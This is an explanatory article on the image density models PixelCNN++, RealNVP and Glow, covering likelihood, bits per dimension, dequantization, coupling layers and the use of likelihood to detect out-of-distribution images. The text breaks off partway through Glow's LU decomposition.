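# PixelCNN++, RealNVP and Glow: image density models and why they give high likelihood to unfamiliar images

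## Density models of images and how they are used to spot unfamiliar inputs

A density model of images is a statistical model, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a probability or probability density to each possible image. Researchers fit it to a collection of training images. The trained model can then generate new images or compute an existing image's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability or density it assigns to that image. PixelCNN++, RealNVP and Glow, which appeared between 2016 and 2018, are three of the best-known models of this kind.

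The log-likelihood seemed useful for detecting unfamiliar images because an image from the same source as the training images (an in-distribution image) should score high, and an image from another source (an out-of-distribution, or OOD, image) should score low. In 2018 researchers reported the reverse, called a likelihood inversion, in which a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers. The competing explanations of this result depend on what a likelihood measures.

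### Probability and density

A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and computers usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. A density model takes the photograph as a list of these 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible lists, and nearly all of them look like television static when displayed as images.

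PixelCNN++ treats pixel values as whole numbers, so it can give each possible image a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. RealNVP and Glow treat pixel values as continuous. Any single exact image then has probability zero, so these two models compute a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at one image is not a probability, and that getting a probability requires integrating the density over a region.

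Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. For example, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. Densities also depend on units. Many programs divide pixel values by 256 before training, which concentrates the same probability in a smaller space and raises the log-density by 8 bits for every colour value. Every image gains the same amount, so the ranking of images does not change, but anyone comparing two published figures has to check that both use the same scale.

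### Maximum likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

The usual training method is maximum likelihood, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training images as high as possible.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode a draw from a distribution with the best possible code. Take a source that emits only four images, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code spends 1 bit on the first, 2 on the second and 3 on each of the others, which averages 1.75 bits, and that is the entropy. Someone who wrongly believed the four images equally likely would spend 2 bits on each. The extra 0.25 bits is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average surcharge for encoding draws from one distribution with a code built for another. In general, for a source p* and a model p,

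average of −log₂ p(x) over draws from p* = entropy of p* + KL divergence of p* from p.

The entropy depends only on the source and not on the model's parameters, so maximising the average log-likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence, as Nalisnick and colleagues note in their derivation.

The average in that formula is taken only over images from the training source. Other images, such as house numbers, affect it only indirectly, because total probability must equal one and any probability the model assigns to them is unavailable for the training images. The objective therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving a training image a tiny probability, but comparatively little for assigning probability where there is no data. In a small example from *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to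 data from several separate clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit avoided giving any data point a tiny probability by placing a good deal of probability in the empty space between clusters.

### Bits per dimension

Most papers report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) interprets the figure as the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead.

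A model that has learned nothing and gives all 256 values equal probability needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per value, or 24,576 bits for a 32 × 32 colour image, the same size as the uncompressed pixel data. A model that reaches 3 bits per dimension needs 9,216 bits for the same image. The table gives average results on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The first two rows and the PixelCNN figure come from van den Oord and colleagues, and the other three come from a comparison in *Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

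| Model | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 8.00 | 24,576 |
| Multivariate Gaussian | 4.70 | 14,438 |
| RealNVP | 3.49 | 10,721 |
| Glow | 3.35 | 10,291 |
| PixelCNN (forerunner of PixelCNN++) | 3.14 | 9,646 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 8,970 |

Even differences in the second decimal place matter, because they add up over all the dimensions of an image. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension comes to 307 bits over a whole image, so the better model gives a typical test image roughly 2 to the power 307 times the probability. The gap between Glow and PixelCNN++ is more than 0.4 bits per dimension.

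A model can also achieve high likelihood and still produce poor-looking samples. Theis and colleagues showed that if an excellent model is replaced by a mixture of 1% that model and 99% white noise, 99 of every 100 samples are noise, yet the log-likelihood of an image falls by at most 6.6 bits.

### Why continuous models need added noise

Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous model can score very well without learning anything about images. It can place a very narrow spike of density on each whole number from 0 to 255, which Uria, Murray and Larochelle (2013) called a "cheating" solution in *RNADE*. If each spike carries 1/256 of the probability and has width 1/1,024, the density at every whole number is 4, or minus 2 bits per dimension. A compression program cannot use fewer than zero bits, so this figure is meaningless. Narrower spikes improve the score without limit, and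 testing on new images does not reveal the problem because their pixel values are whole numbers too.

The usual remedy is dequantization: for each colour value x, the researcher adds a random amount u between 0 and 1 and trains the continuous model on x + u. The noisy values now fall anywhere in the unit interval above each whole number, mostly where the spiky model has almost no density, and its score collapses. Theis and colleagues give a short proof that the remedy works in general. Let q be the model's density, and let Q(x) be the total probability it places in the little cube of noisy versions of image x. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

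average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x).

Q(x) is a probability, so it cannot exceed one. The score on noisy data therefore has an upper limit, and it is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a proper model of whole-number images. RealNVP and Glow thus give only a lower bound for the stored image, even though they compute the density at each noisy point exactly. The bound also allows their figures to be compared with those of whole-number models such as PixelCNN++, with a slight bias against the continuous models.

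The size of that bias depends on the noise. Uniform noise favors a density that is flat across each cube and drops abruptly at its edges, which is hard to produce with a smooth network. In a comparison of partly trained networks, Ho and colleagues gained about 0.127 bits per dimension, or about 390 bits per image, by replacing uniform noise with noise from a second, learned model. Uniform noise is still the standard choice, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), and Nalisnick and colleagues trained all their models with added noise.

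### Bishop's proposal

The idea of using density to detect unfamiliar inputs is older than these networks. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that industrial users could not easily show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

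Later researchers adopted a version of this method in which a density model is trained on the same inputs as the classifier. The density model scores each new input first, and if the density is too low, the system gives no answer. The classifier was trained on few or no examples from regions of low density, so its output there deserves little trust. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

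This method long seemed impractical for images because nobody could fit a good enough density to data with thousands of dimensions. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes PixelCNN++ and Glow as the kind of model that seemed to remove this obstacle. Both compress natural images well and calculate the likelihood directly. Other popular image generators were less suitable because variational autoencoders only approximate the likelihood, and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, provide no usable likelihood.

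Flagging inputs with low density as unfamiliar rests on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs are like. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for this setting. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their density under the OOD source to their density under the training source. Ranking by the training density alone gives the same order if the OOD density is constant, which means that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space of all images. Images spread this way look like static, unlike real unfamiliar inputs such as photographs from another camera or of another subject. Low density might still detect these real inputs, but experiments were needed to find out whether it does.

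### Thresholds and AUROC

A likelihood-based detector flags an image as OOD when its bits per dimension exceed a threshold, since high bits per dimension mean low likelihood. Suppose a model scores four in-distribution images at 2.8, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 bits per dimension, and three OOD images at 3.3, 4.2 and 5.0. With a threshold of 3.6, the detector catches two of the OOD images, misses the one at 3.3 (a false negative) and wrongly flags the in-distribution image at 3.9 (a false positive). Lowering the threshold to 3.2 catches all three OOD images but adds a second false positive, the image at 3.4.

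One can set the threshold from the training images alone, for instance by flagging any input that scores worse than 95% of them. Models tend to fit their training images slightly better than new ones (3.08 against 3.14 bits per dimension for PixelCNN on CIFAR-10), so this produces a few more false alarms than planned. If examples of OOD inputs are available, one can instead tune the threshold to a target error rate, but then the detector has been tuned on the kind of input it is supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

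Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting one half. The small example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The OOD image at 3.3 outranks two familiar images, and the other two OOD images outrank all four. That makes 10 pairs out of 12, an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

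A likelihood inversion appears in a results table as an AUROC below 0.5. If the three OOD images had scored 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, only one pair in 12 would be ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.08. Reversing the score would raise that to 0.92. But the person running the detector would have to know beforehand that the unfamiliar images would get higher likelihoods than the familiar ones, and other kinds of unfamiliar image might not.

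AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are, as Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs will, even if its AUROC is high, raise about 50 false alarms for each OOD input.

### The datasets

Six image collections recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 × 32 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour images of house-number digits at the same size. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. ImageNet is a very large and varied collection of photographs, which density modellers usually shrink to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so an image is only 784 numbers. FashionMNIST has the same format but shows clothes,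 shoes and bags.

An experiment typically trains a model on one collection of images, then scores test images from that collection and another, with both resized to the same dimensions. Resizing can itself affect the likelihood. Van den Oord and colleagues trained one network that scored 3.07 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where lower values mean higher likelihood, and a larger network of the same type that scored 3.86 on ImageNet at 32 × 32. They attributed the difference partly to ImageNet's greater variety and partly to the method of shrinking. The CIFAR-10 images are blurrier, which makes each pixel easier to predict from its neighbours.

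## How PixelCNN++ assigns a probability to an image

PixelCNN++ computes the probability of an image by predicting its pixels one at a time in reading order, row by row from the top and left to right within each row. It relies on the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution:

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one value given all the values before it. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the number of bits needed to encode the whole image is the sum of the bits needed for its values. Three successive values with conditional probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 need 2, 1 and 3 bits, or 6 bits together. The chain rule is exact, so the model's quality depends on how well a network predicts each value from the earlier ones. Researchers call such models autoregressive.

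### The PixelCNN and its masks

PixelCNN++ revises the PixelCNN, a convolutional network that van den Oord and colleagues introduced together with a slower recurrent network, the PixelRNN. A convolution computes a set of numbers, called features, at every position in the image from a small window of inputs around that position, using the same weights everywhere. An ordinary window includes the pixel at its centre and the pixels to the right and below, so the network could get a perfect score by copying the value it was supposed to predict.

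The PixelCNN prevents this with masks, which set some of the weights to zero. In the first layer, mask A removes the current value and everything after it. Later layers use mask B, which also lets each position use its own features from the previous layer, since those features depend only on earlier values. The masks also order the colours, so that red depends on the earlier pixels, green also depends on the red value of the same pixel, and blue depends on both red and green as well. For each colour value, the last layer uses a softmax to produce 256 probabilities that add up to one.

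The pixels that can influence a prediction make up its receptive field, which grows as layers are stacked. In the original design, the receptive field had a blind spot. A masked 3 × 3 filter reaches at most one column to the right for each row it goes up, so a pixel one row up and two columns to the right never influences the prediction, however many layers the network has. The blind spot can take up a quarter of the potential receptive field, according to *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016).

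Their improved network, the Gated PixelCNN, removes the gap with two stacks of convolutions. The vertical stack covers the rows above the current pixel, and the horizontal stack covers the part of the current row to its left. Each horizontal layer receives the output of the vertical stack, but not the reverse, because that would leak information about later pixels. Padding the image on one side and cropping it on the other can have the same effect as masking a filter, because it shifts the window away from the later pixels. The network also multiplies its features by learned gates. It reached 3.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.14 for the PixelCNN.

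### The discretized logistic mixture

*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) kept the two-stack layout but changed most of the rest, starting with the softmax. A softmax treats the 256 brightness values as unrelated categories, so the network has to learn from data that 128 is close to 127 and 129. It also learns to give zero probability to any value that never occurs in training. Producing 256 outputs for every colour value also takes a lot of memory. In *Predicting integers from continuous parameters*, Maat and Bloem (2026) also object that the softmax ignores the order of the values, and they still use PixelCNN++ to test alternatives.

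The obvious alternative, a continuous distribution, had done worse. In a test with one of the recurrent networks, van den Oord and colleagues got 3.06 bits per dimension with a softmax and 3.22 with a continuous mixture. Salimans and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their model assumes that each colour value starts as a continuous brightness and is then rounded to the nearest whole number. The brightness follows a mixture of K logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves much like Gaussians. The probability that a logistic variable with centre μ and width s falls below a point t is σ((t − μ)/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability of a whole number x is therefore the probability that the brightness falls between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

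P(x) = Σₖ πₖ [σ((x + 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ)]

The weights πₖ add up to one, and the network computes all the weights, centres and widths from the earlier pixels.

For x = 0, the interval extends down to minus infinity, so the second σ becomes 0. For x = 255, it extends up to plus infinity, so the first σ becomes 1. The 256 probabilities therefore add up to exactly one. This rule also lets the model put extra probability on the end values, which suits CIFAR-10, where pure white (255) is much more common than the values just below it. With a single component at μ = 254 and s = 2, the formula gives 255 a probability of 0.44 and 254 only 0.12.

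Suppose the mixture has a single component, the true value is 128, and the network predicts μ = 127.3 and s = 2. The probability of the true value is σ(0.6) − σ(0.1) ≈ 0.646 − 0.525 = 0.121, which is a negative log-probability of 3.05 bits. The table shows how this changes for three other predictions.

| Predicted centre μ | Width s | Probability of 128 | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127.3 | 2 | 0.121 | 3.05 |
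| 128 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 1.11 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.0089 | 6.81 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.00000026 | 21.9 |

A narrow prediction adds few bits to the total when the actual pixel value falls within it, but a great many when the value falls outside. The network therefore does best to predict narrowly in flat areas such as clear sky, where the neighbouring pixels almost determine the next value, and widely in fur or leaves. A flat patch adds few bits even if its content is unusual, provided the network predicts it confidently and correctly.

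Several components help when the next value is likely to fall in one of a few separate ranges. At the edge of a dark object against a bright sky, the next pixel may continue the object or begin the sky. One wide curve would spread its probability over all the greys in between. Two narrow curves with equal weights give a negative log-likelihood only one bit higher than the correct curve alone. Salimans and colleagues found that about five components were enough.

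### Whole pixels and linked colours

The original PixelCNN kept three groups of features at every layer, one for each colour, so that green could depend on red through the full depth of the network. Salimans and colleagues judged this unnecessary because the colours of a single pixel are usually related in simple ways. Their network takes only whole earlier pixels as input and predicts the three colours of the next pixel jointly. Nielsen and Winther (2020), in *Closing the Dequantization Gap*, write out the resulting formula. With L(x; μ, s) for the bracketed difference in the previous formula, including its two end cases, it is

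P(r, g, b) = Σₖ πₖ L(r; μᵣₖ, sᵣₖ) × L(g; μ_gₖ + αₖr, s_gₖ) × L(b; μ_bₖ + βₖr + γₖg, s_bₖ)

The centre for green shifts in proportion to the red value, and the centre for blue shifts with both. Suppose the earlier pixels suggest a grey area of uncertain brightness. The network can give red a wide curve and then set α = 1 and μ_g = 0, which centres green's curve on the actual red value. The red value then gets a low probability, but the green and blue values can still get high ones.

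All three colours share the same component k, so a pixel on the edge of an object cannot take its red from the object and its green from the sky. If the curves were Gaussian instead of logistic, the formula would amount to a rounded mixture of three-dimensional Gaussians with unrestricted correlations between the colours. Each component needs one weight, three centres, three widths and three coefficients, so ten components take 100 numbers per pixel, compared with 768 for three softmaxes.

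### Downsampling, short-cuts and dropout

The remaining changes are to the body of the network. For 32 × 32 images it has six blocks of five layers each. After each of the first two blocks, a convolution that moves two pixels at a time halves the height and width of the feature grid, from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 and then to 8 × 8. Two later steps enlarge it again. On a coarse grid, a small filter covers a large part of the image, so the network can relate distant pixels with little computation. Dilated convolutions, which spread a filter's inputs apart, performed equally well but needed more computation.

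Shrinking the grid loses fine detail that the network needs to predict exact pixel values. Salimans and colleagues therefore added short-cut connections that carry features directly from the first block to the sixth, the second to the fifth, and the third to the fourth. When they removed these connections, the network failed to train.

PixelCNN++ also uses dropout, which switches off a random half of certain features at each training step and so makes it harder for the network to memorise images. Without dropout, the network reached less than 2.0 bits per dimension on the training images but ended above 6.0 on the test images, much worse than the 4.70 of a simple multivariate Gaussian. Its test score never fell below 3.0 during training. High likelihood on the training images therefore doesn't guarantee high likelihood on new images from the same source. The samples from this overfitted network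 also looked poor.

### Fast scoring and slow sampling

The network can score an existing image in one pass. Every earlier pixel is already known, and the shifted windows keep each prediction from depending on later pixels, so a graphics processor can compute all 1,024 predictions at once. The program then adds the logarithms of the probabilities predicted for the actual pixels. The predictions can be computed in parallel during training for the same reason.

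Generating an image takes much longer because the program must sample each pixel before the network can predict the next one. A 32 × 32 image needs 1,024 passes in sequence. Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*, reported that a batch of 16 such images took more than 11 minutes on one graphics processor. Most of that work was repetition, since a new pixel changes only some of the features. Storing the unchanged features made generation up to 183 times faster, with the largest gains for large batches. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) describes another approach, which guesses many pixels at once and corrects them repeatedly until they are consistent with one another. On CIFAR-10, it was about twice as fast as the plain method, but only 1.2 times as fast as storing features.

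Slow generation does not matter for detecting unfamiliar images, which requires only scoring.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Salimans and colleagues released PixelCNN++ in January 2017. It scored 2.92 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, the best published result at the time. PixelRNN had scored 3.00, Gated PixelCNN 3.03 and RealNVP 3.49. Later models have scored better. The diffusion model in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, which generates images by gradually removing noise, matches the best reported likelihood on this dataset.

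Salimans and colleagues also tested some of their changes separately. When they replaced the logistic mixture with a softmax, the network trained more slowly, even though the softmax version was strictly more flexible. They cautioned that the mixture might not help the original PixelCNN in the same way, because its architecture differed. When they dropped the rounding and fitted a continuous mixture to dequantized pixels, the score worsened from 2.92 to 3.11.

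Nielsen and Winther showed that PixelCNN++ can be written as a simple flow, the same type of model as RealNVP and Glow. They also reproduced both figures and traced the difference between them. They trained an intermediate version that had to predict noisy values but received the earlier pixels as clean whole numbers. This version had a dequantized score of 2.99 and an exact likelihood of 2.94. The looseness of the dequantization bound therefore accounts for about 0.05 bits, and training on the bound instead of the exact likelihood accounts for another 0.02. The other 0.12 appeared when the earlier pixels were noisy too, which is close to how researchers usually train RealNVP and Glow. Some of the gap between those models and PixelCNN++ may therefore come from how they treat whole numbers rather than from modeling images less well.

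### How much of the likelihood is local

Van den Oord and colleagues found that their networks with wider receptive fields scored better, and that the PixelCNN, which had the narrowest, scored worst. They suggested that a large receptive field was important. Salimans and colleagues tested this by removing the downsampling from PixelCNN++ and using fewer layers, so that each prediction could depend only on a small window of earlier pixels. They tried two window sizes. The smaller was a rectangle 11 pixels wide and 5 high above the current pixel, plus 5 pixels to its left, for a total of 60. The larger was 15 wide and 8 high, plus 7 pixels to the left, for a total of 127. On average, a pixel in a 32 × 32 image has about 512 pixels before it.

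Cutting layers also makes a network less powerful. To compensate, two variants add processing at each position without changing the window. The table gives the scores in bits per dimension.

| Window | Plain | Extra 1 × 1 layers | Extra links between feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 5 | 3.11 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 15 × 8 | 3.07 | 3.04 | 3.03 |

All of these networks beat the original PixelCNN, and the best equalled the Gated PixelCNN. With the 11 × 5 window, extra processing alone improved the score as much as moving to the larger window did in the plain network. The networks with the larger window also had more layers, so the additional pixels may not account for all of the improvement in the table. Samples from the best small network had plausible detail but lacked global structure.

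A uniform guess takes 8 bits per dimension. The best small network reduces this by 4.97 bits and the full PixelCNN++ by 5.08, so the small window is enough for about 98% of the reduction. The uniform guess is a very weak baseline, but the share is still 94% when measured from the multivariate Gaussian, which takes 4.70 bits. The remaining 0.11 bits per dimension add up to 338 bits per image, though some of that difference may come from the full network's greater power rather than its wider window. A window 15 pixels wide also spans nearly half of a CIFAR-10 image, enough to include a good part of an animal or a car, so "local" here covers more than texture.

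The subject of a picture has very little effect on the total. Knowing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to provides at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits on average, while the whole image takes roughly 9,000. Van den Oord and colleagues gave the Gated PixelCNN the correct label out of 1,000 ImageNet classes, which provides at most 10 bits. The likelihood hardly changed, but the samples looked much better. In *PixelCNN Models with Auxiliary Variables for Natural Image Modeling*, Kolesnikov (2016) argued that uncertainty about low-level detail such as texture dominates the training objective, so learning the shapes of objects improves it little.

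*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) repeated the experiment with much smaller windows. Its network used the same kind of logistic mixture, but each prediction depended only on the 24 preceding pixels within three rows up and three columns to either side. This network scored 3.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.12 for the full PixelCNN, and its samples were locally consistent but showed nothing recognisable. On the clothing images of FashionMNIST, a network that used just four neighbouring pixels scored 3.17. The 24-pixel window lowered the score to 2.89, and widening the window further lowered it by only another 0.01, although the full network reached 2.78.

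Zhang and colleagues then scored SVHN house numbers with the two networks they had trained on CIFAR-10, and both gave 2.13 bits per dimension. The distant pixels that had helped the full network predict animals and vehicles made no difference to its score for house numbers.

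## How RealNVP and Glow assign a density to an image

RealNVP and Glow pass the whole image x through an invertible function f, rather than predicting pixels one after another. The function turns the image into an equally long list of numbers, z = f(x). Training adjusts f until the lists from training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian, in which each number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Such a model is called a normalizing flow. It generates an image by drawing z at random and applying the inverse of f. To score an existing image, it computes z, takes the Gaussian density at z, and corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

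### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose x is a single number and f has slope 4 there, so f maps a short interval of width w around x to an interval of width 4w around z. A draw falls in the first interval exactly when its mapped value falls in the second, so both intervals have the same probability. Probability is density times width, which gives p(x) × w = p(z) × 4w, or p(x) = 4 p(z). The factor of 4 is the correction. For a given p(z), the more f stretches the space around x, the higher the density at x.

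For an image, f turns a tiny cube around x into a tiny slanted box around z. The ratio of the two volumes is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, the table that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|.

The second part is the volume term. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two parts oppose each other in training. The Gaussian term is highest at z = 0, so it moves the mapped images towards zero. The volume term keeps them apart, because collapsing them all onto zero would squeeze space and make that term very negative.

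This formula is hard to use for images because ordinary networks are not invertible and the determinant takes a lot of computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and a general-purpose method needs on the order of 3,072³, or 29 billion, operations to find its determinant. Training would repeat this for every image at every step.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a single value is 10.1, and the network predicts 10 and scales the error by 4. Then z = (10.1 − 10) × 4 = 0.4. In natural logarithms, the standard Gaussian contributes a constant of −0.92 and a penalty of −z²/2 = −0.08, and the volume term is log 4 = 1.39. The log-density is −0.92 − 0.08 + 1.39 ≈ 0.39.

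Now suppose the network predicts 7.1, an error of 3, and still scales by 4. Then z = 12, the penalty is −72, and the log-density falls to −71.5. The error lowers the log-density by about 104 bits. The table adds the results for a network that scales by only 0.25, which reduces the penalty for an error.

| Prediction | Scale | z | Penalty −z²/2 | Volume term | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
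| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | −0.00 | −1.39 | −2.31 |
| 7.1 | 4 | 12 | −72.00 | 1.39 | −71.53 |
| 7.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.28 | −1.39 | −2.59 |

The best scale for an error of size e is 1/e. For an error of 0.1, the best scale is 10, which gives a volume term of 2.30. For an error of 3, it is 1/3, which gives −1.10. Accurate prediction allows a large volume term, so smooth patches get a high density, as they do with PixelCNN++. Large errors lower the density more than they do in PixelCNN++, because the Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the error, while PixelCNN++'s logistic penalty grows roughly in proportion to it.

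*Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017) uses the same calculation to connect flows with autoregressive models. An autoregressive model with Gaussian predictions gives a mean and standard deviation for each value, based on the values before it. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is an invertible map from data to Gaussian noise, so the model is a flow.

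### Coupling layers

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density Estimation Using Real NVP*, introduced a step that is easy to invert and has a cheap determinant. They called it an affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where the multiplication is entry by entry, and s and t are neural networks. The first part passes through unchanged. The second is scaled and shifted by amounts that depend only on the first. The one-dimensional example has this form with exp(s) = 4 and t = −40, since 4 × 10.1 − 40 = 0.4.

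The inverse is

x₁ = y₁

x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) × exp(−s(y₁)).

Because y₁ equals x₁, the program can feed y₁ to the same two networks and get the same scales and shifts. It never has to invert either network, so s and t can be arbitrarily complex.

The Jacobian of the layer has four blocks:

| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on y₁ | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| Effect on y₂ | complicated derivatives of s and t | exp(s) on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |

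Everything above the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the complicated block drops out and the volume term is

log |det| = Σⱼ sⱼ(x₁).

The program only has to add up scales it has already computed. A drawing of the two-number case shows why. A small square becomes a parallelogram. The scale sets its height, and the dependence on x₁ only makes it lean, which does not change its area.

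Each coupling layer leaves half the values unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. The determinants of successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add. The volume term of a stack of coupling layers is therefore the sum of the predicted scales s across all layers.

An additive coupling layer is the special case in which s is always zero. It shifts values without stretching them, so its volume term is zero for every input. Dinh and two colleagues used additive layers in NICE, a flow from 2014. RealNVP stands for "real-valued non-volume preserving", which refers to the scaling it added.

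### RealNVP from pixels to Gaussian noise

RealNVP starts with dequantized pixel values, which lie between 0 and 256. A Gaussian has no such limits, so Dinh and colleagues first spread the values over an unbounded range. For each pixel value x, they compute u = 0.05 + 0.95 × x/256 and then take the logit, log(u/(1 − u)). This maps 0 to −2.9, 128 to 0.1, and values just below 256 to large positive numbers. The logit also stretches space, by about 11 times as much at brightness 250 as at 128, and the reported likelihoods account for this.

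The first three coupling layers split the image like a checkerboard. In the first, the "black" pixels stay fixed and determine the scales and shifts for the "white" ones. The second layer reverses these roles, and the third switches them back. The four nearest neighbours of each changed pixel are fixed, which makes the pixel easy to predict. The networks s and t are convolutional, with skip connections between their layers. The output of s passes through a bounded function and is multiplied by a learned factor, which limits how far one coupling layer can stretch its input.

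Next, the squeeze operation turns each block of 2 × 2 pixels into a single position with four times as many channels. A channel is one grid of numbers, such as the red values. A 32 × 32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16 × 16 grid with 12 channels. The operation only rearranges the values, so its volume term is zero. Three more coupling layers then split the data by channel, each keeping half of the channels fixed and changing the other half.

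At this point RealNVP sets aside half of the 3,072 numbers as finished Gaussian noise and sends the other 1,536 to the next scale, where the same sequence can begin again. The last scale has four checkerboard layers. For CIFAR-10 the model reduces the resolution only once, so it has ten coupling layers in all. Setting numbers aside saves memory and computation. It also gives the early layers a direct training signal, since half of their output enters the likelihood without passing through later layers.

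RealNVP sets aside the numbers for fine local detail first and keeps those for coarser features until the end. Dinh and colleagues tested what the coarse numbers capture by keeping only the last 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 6.25% of an image's numbers and redrawing the rest at random. They judged that even the coarsest numbers captured graphic properties more than high-level concepts, and suggested that the heavy use of convolution was the reason. When they generated images up to ten times as large as the training images, the model filled the extra space with a consistent texture.

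Finally, RealNVP applies batch normalization to the output of each coupling layer. For each output dimension, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both estimated from a small batch of training images. This is another rescaling, so it subtracts the sum of the logarithms of those standard deviations from the volume term. Because batch statistics are unreliable when batches are small, Dinh and colleagues mixed in a running average from earlier batches. They reported that batch normalization let them train more layers and reduced the instability common in models with learned scales.

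### What Glow changes

*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) keeps RealNVP's affine coupling layer, squeeze and factoring out. It rebuilds the rest around a repeated "step of flow", which consists of a normalization called actnorm, a learned mixing of the channels, and a coupling layer. The CIFAR-10 model has three levels of 32 steps each, for a total of 96 coupling layers.

Actnorm replaces batch normalization with a scale and a shift for each channel, initially set so that the first batch of images comes out with mean 0 and variance 1 in each channel. Training then adjusts them like any other parameters, without using batch statistics. Kingma and Dhariwal needed this because each processor could fit only one of their largest images at a time, and batch normalization becomes noisier as batches shrink.

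The second part deals with a weakness of channel splits. If the same channels always stayed fixed, they would never change, so something has to reshuffle the channels between coupling layers. RealNVP used the equivalent of reversing their order. Glow multiplies the c channel values at every position by a learned c × c matrix W, an operation known as an invertible 1 × 1 convolution. Reversal and every other reordering are special cases of such a matrix. W starts as a random rotation, which has a volume term of zero. On a grid of height h and width w, its volume term is

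h × w × log |det W|.

Finding det W takes on the order of c³ operations, compared with h × w × c² for applying the matrix. At Glow's last level for CIFAR-10, which has a 4 × 4 grid and 48 channels, these come to about 111,000 and 37,000, so the determinant is the larger cost. Kingma and Dhariwal avoid this by writing W in LU form:

W = P L (U + diag(s)).

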